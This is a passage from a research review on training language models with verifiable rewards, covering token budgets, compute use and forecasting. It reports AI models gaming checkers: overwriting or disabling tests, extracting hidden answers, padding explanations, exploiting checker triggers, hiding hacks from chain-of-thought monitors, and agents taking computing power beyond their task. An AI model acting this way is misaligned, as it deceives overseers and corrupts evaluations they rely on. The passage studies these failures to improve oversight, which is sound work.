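Aggarwal and Welleck used a fixed price in *L1* (2025). They put a token budget in each question and trained the model on

R − α × |tokens used − budget|,

where R is the usual reward of 1 or 0. With α at 0.0003, missing the budget by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. In this version an answer that is too short loses as much as one that is too long, so the model learns to follow an instruction about length. A second version treats the budget as a ceiling. The trained models kept fairly close to their budgets, and accuracy rose with the budget by a similar amount for each doubling, much like o1's curve. A tight budget therefore does cost accuracy on hard mathematics.

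A loss of accuracy isn't inevitable, however. *RPO* (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to 4,096 tokens per answer and repeating each experiment three times. With a reward that accounted for length, its method reached higher accuracy than GRPO and DAPO. Without that part of the reward, accuracy could fall. These are small models with short answers by 2026 standards, so the result may not carry over to problems that need hours of work.

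More reasoning sometimes makes answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues built tasks to elicit this effect, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers. As Claude models reasoned for longer, they became more likely to get distracted by the irrelevant material. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that R1 sometimes reasons excessively about easy questions. An agent that weighed the value of each further token would stop before its answers got worse, unless it misjudged that value. Overthinking looks more like a habit that helped on hard problems and spread to easy ones than a result of such weighing.

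### Telling a search for computing from a habit

A model that calculated the value of extra computing would use more of it on hard questions. R1 does this to some extent, writing less for simple tasks and more for complex ones. But this is weak evidence that R1 calculates that value, because a long multiplication takes more lines than a short one anyway. DeepSeek also taught R1 part of the pattern before reinforcement learning, by preparing worked examples of very easy sums, such as 1 + 1, with deliberately brief reasoning.

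A model's response to a token penalty, or price, is also ambiguous if the penalty is part of training. A model that seeks reward will write less when tokens reduce its reward, but so will a model that is a bundle of habits, because training weakens whichever habits lead to long answers. A penalty that the model had never met in training would better distinguish the two. For example, the question could state that each 1,000 tokens will lose a tenth of a point today and half a point tomorrow. A model that adjusted its length sensibly to both, without any practice, would be doing something close to the calculation in the price condition. It might still be simply following an instruction, so the experiment would also need cases in which ignoring the penalty scored better.

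Attempts to get round a limit would be stronger evidence that a model seeks computing power. A model limited to 2,000 tokens of reasoning might keep working in the part of the output reserved for the answer, or save its notes to a file and read them back later. If it had practised this in training, trial and error would be enough to explain it. Habit would be a much poorer explanation if the model got round a new kind of limit the first time it met one, and did so only when the answer was still in doubt. A model answering mathematics questions in plain text has hardly any opportunity to do this, whereas the agents that took computing power from outside their task in July 2026 had plenty.

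The increase in the length of R1-Zero's responses does not clearly pass any of these tests. The model learned to use more computing power, and training rewarded it when that led to correct answers. The goal condition requires that the model used more because it expected to score better, which is much harder to show.

### Samples, tools and sub-agents

Longer reasoning is only one way for a system to use more computing power within an episode. It can also make several attempts and keep the best, run programs, or hand parts of the job to copies of itself. The oracle argument depends on who decides how much computing power the system uses.

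The operator usually decides how many parallel samples to run, as OpenAI did when it tested o1. During GRPO training, an attempt also gets no benefit from the others in its group, because each is scored separately and another's success lowers its advantage.

A tool call lets the model partly decide how much computing to use. It also makes the number of tokens a poor measure of computing. A script of 100 tokens can search a billion cases and occupy a processor for an hour, and a penalty on tokens doesn't count any of that work. The model therefore does better under the penalty by moving calculations out of its reasoning and into programs. Developers often want this, because a program multiplies more reliably than a language model. But a developer who penalizes tokens may reduce the visible reasoning while total computing goes up.

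Sub-agents give a model more control over computing power than longer reasoning does, because the model can decide how many copies work on a problem. Suppose each sub-agent has a 2% chance of finding a proof, the attempts are independent and a reliable check recognises any success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with ten sub-agents and 70% with sixty. If the reward depends only on the proof and there is no penalty for using more sub-agents, starting sixty is better than starting ten. A cap on the length of a single attempt doesn't prevent this unless it also covers the copies. Unlike R1-Zero, such a model can use computing power beyond its own attempt, although only within limits that somebody has set.

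*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 2026) documents one example, an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, and a proof would give the best possible estimates of how the prime numbers are distributed. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which ran 2,400 shell commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the known minimum proportion of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

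The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, about 470 times R1-Zero's final cap. Two sub-agents developed the main ideas, 13 contributed to them, another 13 checked the arguments, and two more helped write the paper. The remaining 30, half the total, looked for new ideas and found none. Running that many unsuccessful searches is sensible when a single success is very valuable and checking is reliable.

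Claude had a good opportunity here to show eagerness for computing power, but it showed something closer to the opposite. It doubted that it could make progress, and Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". A person supplied the persistence that, in Bostrom's argument, comes from the machine.

That is one case, and it doesn't show why Claude started each new piece of work. Anthropic also published an annotated record of one sub-agent's run, but the record omits the model's private reasoning and gives only the length of each silent interval. Much of the evidence about whether the model was considering computing power would be in the omitted reasoning.

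### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In Bostrom's scenario, an AI turns the Solar System into hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) recalled Bostrom's scenario when reporting the news in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the accepted formal statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

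These precautions are relevant to the influence condition. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless told to, but he still built a formally verified checker, which the communities used on Alpöge's code. An error is very unlikely to have fooled all the checkers at once, but their verdict doesn't cover how the prover got its computers.

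Much less is public about the work on the Riemann hypothesis than about the August run. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a timeline in which the work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) notes that Anthropic had not released the model. A 2026 post on the personal blog Grey Enlightenment, which argues that an ordinary $200 subscription would not have been enough for the proof, points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The blogger guessed that it was at least 1,000 times the amount behind a smaller result of his own, for which he had paid about $1,300 in subscriptions and extra usage.

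Little evidence supports that guess, but the size of the output gives a rough lower bound. An unpublished, AI-generated written version runs to more than 250,000 pages. At 500 tokens a page, that is 125 million tokens, about four times the output of the whole August run, not counting the Lean code or any failed attempts.

The computing power seems to have come through Alpöge's position at Anthropic, but he has not explained how the company allotted it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he had discussed a constraint on the timing with the company's leadership, so they knew about the result before the public did. No published account describes Claude obtaining hardware it had not been given.

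Alpöge also guided the work. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge worked with the model for months and did far more than type in the question. In the statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge writes that he led Claude to the right setting for combining two ideas, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. This process was very different from giving an oracle a question and letting it decide for itself how to settle it.

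Yudkowsky still took the proof as a warning. He argued that the methods behind it should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. Williams thought the ability might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming. Neither view depends on Claude having wanted more computers.

The proof is a poor test of Bostrom's warning, because he predicts a search for resources only when all his conditions hold together. The doubt condition surely held for most of the six weeks. Claude's reach was quite different from that of the AI in Bostrom's example, which could overcome all opposition, because Claude worked with a person who could stop or redirect it. The condition that more computing be worth the risk of taking it probably failed too, since a system with a generous permitted supply gains less from stealing more and could lose what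 it has. As for the goal condition, nobody has shown that Claude chose its steps because it expected a reward for the proof.

People who accept Bostrom's argument and people who reject it would both have expected Claude to stay within the computing power it was given. The result does refute the cruder belief that any machine able to settle the Riemann hypothesis would already be beyond human control. A harder test of Bostrom's argument would be a case where the model used up its permitted computing power before finishing the proof and could reach more machines.

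## 2025 to 2026: how models learn to satisfy the checker without solving the task

Several independent checkers examined the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but few training tasks get that much scrutiny. R1-Zero could meet the influence condition only through a flaw in its checker. The relevance of the old warning about oracles that take over their judges therefore depends on how common such flaws are and whether models learn to exploit them.

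A checker can make two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer, called a false positive, and rejecting a right one, called a false negative. Suppose a task asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists (1, 5) and (2, 4, 9). A program that returns the last number passes both tests, which is a false positive. If a checker compares answers character by character and the stored answer is 1/2, it will reject 0.5, which is a false negative. False positives make reward hacking possible, in which a model earns reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

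### Where checkers go wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that programs that compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In one collection of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right, and most of these differed from the stored answer only in notation, formatting or language. Wrong acceptances are rare in mathematics, but one checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the stored number is 10,000 or more. It would accept 40,421 for 470 × 86, although the correct answer is 40,420.

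Software tests more often err by accepting wrong code, because they try only some of the possible inputs. In an audit by Rajan, cited in the survey, an automated attacker got a known-wrong patch past the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems.

Language models that act as judges also tend to accept too many answers, sometimes even one with no content, such as a single colon. GPT-4o accepted such symbols and stock opening phrases 14.6% of the time, and Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time. Both models are old, but larger judges were not reliably less prone to this error.

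Even a proof checker such as Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay on why models cheat, gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems reviewed by expert mathematicians. The research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions. In the part of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI audited, 18.8% of tasks had tests for features that the task description never mentioned. FrontierMath is a test and not training material, but companies probably train models on many less carefully prepared tasks, and a model that does everything right will fail some of them.

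### Why impossible tasks reward cheating

If the stored answer is wrong, no honest attempt can match it. When all eight attempts in a group fail, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from the question. This wastes some of the developer's computing power but doesn't make the model worse.

Now suppose only one of the eight attempts passes, and it does so by a trick such as rewriting the test. GRPO's formula gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven honest attempts −0.38. A correct solution to a very hard problem would get the same +2.65 if it were the only attempt to pass, because the formula uses only the rewards.

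The trick gets its largest advantage when no honest attempt in the group passes, and that advantage shrinks as more of them pass. If three honest attempts pass alongside the trick, each of the four gets an advantage of +1.00. If all seven others pass, the trick gets no advantage.

DAPO, which skips questions whose attempts all succeed or all fail, can make this worse. It leaves an impossible task out of training until an attempt passes by cheating.

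The trick has to turn up by chance before training can reward it. R1-Zero's training run had about 333,000 groups of attempts. If 1% of the groups in a run that size involved impossible tasks, and one in a thousand attempts at those tasks found a trick, about 0.8% of those groups of eight would contain one. Training would then reward a trick in roughly 27 groups, before counting any increase as tricks became more common. Whether 27 strong updates are enough depends on how similar the tricks are, because training can strengthen one shared habit much more easily than 27 unrelated ones.

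### Coding agents that tamper with their tests

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published a paper on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the early reports of coding agents that gamed their evaluations. The agents overwrote tests, replaced scoring functions, deleted the checks inside a test or made a program stop early so that nothing could fail.

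In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on reward hacking in realistic training environments. According to the summary in Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, it showed that a model that learns to hack can then misbehave much more widely. This is evidence against the hope that what a model learns from a flawed task will stay confined to that task. Zhang suggests that this spread depends on the behaviour counting as cheating, so a program that passes weak tests through an honest mistake might not have the same effect.

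In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small version of the coding problem in which they could count every case of cheating. The model must combine a given set of numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 46 from 3, 7 and 25 by writing 25 + 3 × 7. The numbers and target are in one file and the test is in another, and the model can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to 35 and writing 3 + 7 + 25, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Training rewarded the model when the test passed, while the researchers separately recorded whether it had solved the original puzzle.

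Two of the eight models the researchers trained learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while the other six got better at the puzzle. The researchers then trained those six to copy about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated after failing to find an answer. Two of the six models began to cheat heavily within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Their cheating rate peaked at 80–90%, and they solved fewer puzzles honestly than before. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation, while Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

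The copied examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat by itself always changed the target. Models that cheated at the puzzle went on to cheat at ordinary programming problems. A few examples of cheating, copied in an earlier stage, were enough for reinforcement learning to build on, which fits the earlier finding that it mostly makes existing behaviour more common.

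### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

A model can exploit a test without having access to it. Helff and colleagues studied puzzles in which a model gets descriptions of several trains and the direction each one travels. The model has to find a short rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the given directions.

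An answer that just lists each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") will pass, although it contains no rule. To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

Models trained with verifiable rewards, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and the open model Olmo 3, often produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, never did. Some of GPT-5's lists were phrased as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues consider this a possible sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. GPT-5 may equally have phrased them this way because the task asks for a rule, and this is the easiest way to make a list look like one.

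The shortcuts came mostly from the harder puzzles, with 458 in the upper ten difficulty levels and 40 in the lower ten. They also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. It isn't clear from these counts what the extra reasoning was for, but a model that searches longer for a rule without finding one has more occasion to fall back on a list.

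These models differ in many ways besides their training, so comparing the families can't show that the training caused the lists. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, changing only the checker. One copy had the ordinary checker and the other had the stricter renaming check. With the ordinary checker, more answers passed than survived renaming, and the gap kept growing. The gap stayed close to zero with the renaming check.

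### Training against checkers with known flaws

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately added flaws to a checker to see which ones matter. They trained models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and rewarded them using the faulty checker. Because they knew every right answer, they could also track the models' real accuracy during training.

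Random errors mostly slowed the training down. Let f be the chance that a wrong answer passes and m the chance that a right answer fails. A right answer then earns 1 − m on average and a wrong one earns f, so training favours right answers by

J = (1 − m) − f.

If the checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, right answers earn 0.6 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The difference, J, is 0.2, so training still favors right answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. The model's score on a set of MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

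This tolerance has limits. In the same experiment, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, although J was still 0.4. Plesner and colleagues found that wrong rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of attempts did little damage, but wrong rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Checker errors that a model can trigger are much more harmful. Egashira and colleagues made one checker accept any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and went on doing mostly sensible arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under an exact checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result. Nearly every attempt then passed, so training no longer favoured correct answers.

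The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how training will turn out. A trigger that the model almost never produces causes few errors at first, but training can make it common enough to dominate the run. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it earned too little extra reward compared with trying to answer. When a checker instead rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

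*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the reasons a model gives. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Only 124,416 situations were possible, so a program could work out exactly which facts each decision depended on and give every explanation a true score. Training against this exact checker raised the model's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871.

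One faulty checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with them, and a typical one late in training cited eight facts where three mattered. The faulty checker scored these explanations at 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667.

Another checker, the closest to ordinary RLVR, looked only at whether the model said "allow" or "block". The model could already do that, so every attempt passed and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Other flaws, including those of a language-model judge, did no harm because better explanations still tended to score higher. The damage from the padding checker appeared in all ten repetitions with other models and settings, but its size varied too much to predict.

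### Leaky tests in ordinary use

These researchers planted the flaws themselves, which may make exploitation look easier than it usually is. Zhang examined existing flaws in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks already in use, with about three tests per task. MBPP+ later added about a hundred more tests per task. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. He repeated this five times, and had committed to the main analysis before collecting the data.

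The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the model trained on them finished only 0.20 points behind the other model. The gap was likely no more than 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

False positives did not become more common during the 400 training steps. About half were programs with real bugs, and in the rest the additional tests were arguably too strict. The untrained model had already produced the same wrong answers. In the largest category Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none looked like a deliberate exploit. The leak probably did so little damage because a bug that happens to pass one task's tests does not help with the next, so there is no general trick for training to strengthen.

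The results were broadly the same for two other model families. But all the models were very small by 2026 standards, and a more capable model might detect what the weak tests had in common. Gupta and Joshi raise a similar caution about the whole field, because 44 of the 46 studies they found that train a model use one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on MATH problems when its rewards were completely random, and it had apparently been trained on many of the problems before. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards.

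### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of counting cheats

Most evidence about larger models comes from tests run after training. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. It reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software.

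In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

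The estimate rises at least 24-fold if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the exploit hadn't been there. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work the test was meant to measure.

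METR's results show that the model exploited checkers, so the influence condition can hold for a strong model with tools even when the right answer is settled in advance. They don't show that the model wanted a high score, which would take separate tests of motive. The model also didn't bring in outside resources through these exploits, whereas agents in July 2026 took access and computing power to pass a test.

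### Stricter checkers

Fixing a checker's known flaws often stops models from exploiting them. The renaming check removed the lists in Helff and colleagues' study. Gupta and Joshi report that better protection for the programs that grade AI agents cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success.

New ways to fool a checker are harder to anticipate. One team found meaningless phrases that fooled a language-model judge and trained the judge to reject them. Average false positives during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses they had caused stopped. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Using AI to write better tests also has problems. In Rajan's audit, a language model wrote replacement tests, and 61.9% of them rejected a correct solution.

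*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers can't find a checker's errors from the training record alone. Suppose a model passes on 45% of its attempts at the start, 40% with right answers and 5% with wrong ones. Later it passes on 80%, 30% with right answers and 50% with wrong ones. Reward has nearly doubled, but the share of right answers has fallen by a quarter. Another model might also go from 45% to 80%, with every accepted answer right. If the prompts, answers and verdicts are the same, the two records are identical, because the record doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong. No method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of right answers.

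The remedy is outside knowledge, such as human audits of some accepted answers. Moya and colleagues used such audits to correct the training of a language model, which then made fewer errors that the checker accepted and gave more right answers. The audits have to be frequent enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced their "python" checker with an exact one every tenth step, but this did not prevent the collapse. Replacing it every second step did, although the model kept writing the trigger.

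Perfect checking of results may not be enough either. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that it could write special cases for faulty tests, then removed every solution that contained one. A model trained on the remaining, honest solutions still cheated more than before. The essay suggests that it learned this tendency from the reasoning behind those solutions.

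### Credit for admitting failure

A model that reports being stuck on an impossible task usually earns the same zero as one that submits a wrong answer. The essay argues that this teaches models never to stop. Developers can give partial credit for an honest "I can't do this", but if they do this only on short tasks, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist, a model may learn to give up early or never to give up. The author admits having no direct evidence about how companies design these tasks.

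Partial credit for admitting failure helps less than one might expect when an exploit is available. If, in the same group of eight, one successful exploit earns 1, three attempts admit failure for 0.3 each, and four give wrong answers for 0, the advantages are +2.38 for the exploit, +0.20 for admitting failure and −0.74 for a wrong answer. Admitting failure now beats giving a wrong answer, but the exploit is still reinforced about twelve times as strongly. Admitting failure earns more on average than trying the exploit only if the exploit works less than 30% of the time.

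Too much credit creates a different problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay b for a reply nobody can check and r for an attempt that passes. If attempts succeed with probability p, they pay better on average when

p × r / b > 1.

One model answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly before reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the reward for "I don't know" has to be less than about 0.7, or the model gets more reward by never answering. No run that met this condition at the start collapsed into never answering. Runs that narrowly missed it sometimes recovered, because the model's success rate improved before it had stopped trying.

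The same rule applies when the uncheckable reply is a bluff. A model asked whether a program is correct can always say yes, which a limited set of tests can't confirm, or it can say no and supply an input on which the program fails. A larger reward for a proven bug discourages the bluff, but when the reward was three times the break-even level, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

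### Penalising what the model writes about its shortcuts

Models often discuss a shortcut in their chain of thought before taking it, so a developer might try to stop cheating by penalising such thoughts. Google estimated the effect of training on the chain of thought by analysing a run it had already carried out.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

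If the features of the solutions fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest drop in hacking while the total increased.

This was a small run and not part of any model Google released. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the direct pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause.

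METR took GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a fairly good sign for the same reason. OpenAI had avoided training against the chain of thought, and METR thought more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up there too. METR would worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

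## 2025 to 2026: training on forecasts whose outcomes are known later

Developers don't need an answer key or a set of tests to train a model on forecasts, because the outcomes become known later. The model gives a probability that something will happen by a certain date, and after that date a program scores the probability against what happened. Forecasting also revives the early worry about influence, because people who read a forecast may act on it and change the outcome.

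### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Most of this work uses the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so developers use the negative of the score as the reward. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes, an unskilled forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

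Suppose the event's true probability is q. The average loss is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecast's error, which is zero when p = q. The second is the event's unpredictability. If q is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 loses 0.21 on average, while 0.5 loses 0.25 and 1 loses 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters can't improve their average score by reporting something they don't believe. A checker that only marked "yes" or "no" as right or wrong would not give forecasters this incentive to report the probability they believe. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding correctness alone doesn't penalise overconfidence.

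Honest forecasts score best only if the forecaster can't change q. Most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster can't, usually without saying so. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a rare explicit statement of this assumption from 1956, that neither the forecaster nor the person asking "can influence the predicted event".

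### Training on questions that have already resolved

A language model's training text ends at some date, so developers can ask it about later events whose outcomes they already know, instead of waiting for new ones. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. They picked a random date while each question was open and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because a second pass would have taught it the outcomes. A further run added 100,000 questions written by a language model.

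GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's scores favoured overconfident forecasts here. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the attempts in a group forecast 0.9 while the other half forecast 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't. Its expected loss (0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019) is larger than its expected gain (0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009), so the honest forecast of 0.9 scores better on average. After the division, both differences are the same size, so training favours the forecast of 1 because it scores better nine times out of ten.

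With ordinary GRPO and no other safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' experiment were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Their best version used a different algorithm and combined seven forecasts for each question. On 1,265 later questions, this fairly small model had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices at the same moments.

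Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. The forecasting model gives an answer and a probability c that it is right. A version of the Brier score adapted to these questions gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported as c = 0.1, scores only 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with c = 0 scores 0. A model trained with this score answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time.

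Chandak and colleagues therefore added a point for a right answer. This raises the average reward for the 10% guess to 0.11 without changing the best probability to report. "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. On 302 new questions, the finished 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters.

Training a model with a proper score doesn't guarantee good probabilities. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, tried to train a model to estimate each team's chance of winning while an American football game is in progress. Rewarding the model based on what happened failed, even though the true probability would in theory have scored best.

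### Learning what to look up

In these experiments, someone other than the model chose the evidence. The same was true in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic. It describes training the 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 means perfect foresight. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only three points.

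Newer work also trains models to search for evidence, a small and permitted version of the information-seeking that Yudkowsky expected from an oracle. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 106 billion parameters on 1,028 past events. The model made forecasts at several dates before each event resolved, using an archive that contained only articles available by each date. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score added up the squared errors for all outcomes. The score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of new questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another.

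To find out where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave one set of language models the articles that the trained and untrained models had collected. The trained model's articles improved the score of every model in the set, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When both were given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Training had made the model somewhat better at finding information and much better at turning it into probabilities.

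In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, partly because it learned to stop repeating searches that had found nothing. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, which was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market's prices still scored 0.189. When the models could see those prices, none reliably beat them.

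One of the published records also shows that bad reasoning can get a good score. The trained model was asked, as of June 2026, how likely Donald Trump was to hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. Its notes included the possibility that Trump would change approach "if elected 2024". It forecast 20%, the question resolved as "no", and the model received an excellent score of 0.04.

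### Text written after the event

A model trained on past questions can also score well by finding text written after the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this temporal leakage and argues that its many forms make claims about AI forecasters hard to trust.

Search engines can leak information about outcomes. A news site may update an article without changing its date, and later events can affect which pages rank highest. The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. Suppose a researcher in June collects resolved questions of the form "Will X happen before December?" If X hasn't happened, the question is usually still open, so nearly all the resolved ones have the answer "yes". Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

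Even the wording of a question can reveal the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' software selected contained the answer. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned shortcuts. The reward was accurate in each case, since the answer matched the outcome, but it reinforced looking up answers, which is useless for an event that nobody has written about yet.

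Afifi and colleagues blocked betting sites, removed pages and lines with later dates, and had a language model judge whether each remaining result revealed the outcome. Such filters don't catch leaks through training itself. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The model hadn't seen the test questions, but it could have learned things from later outcomes that no forecaster knew at the time of the tournament.

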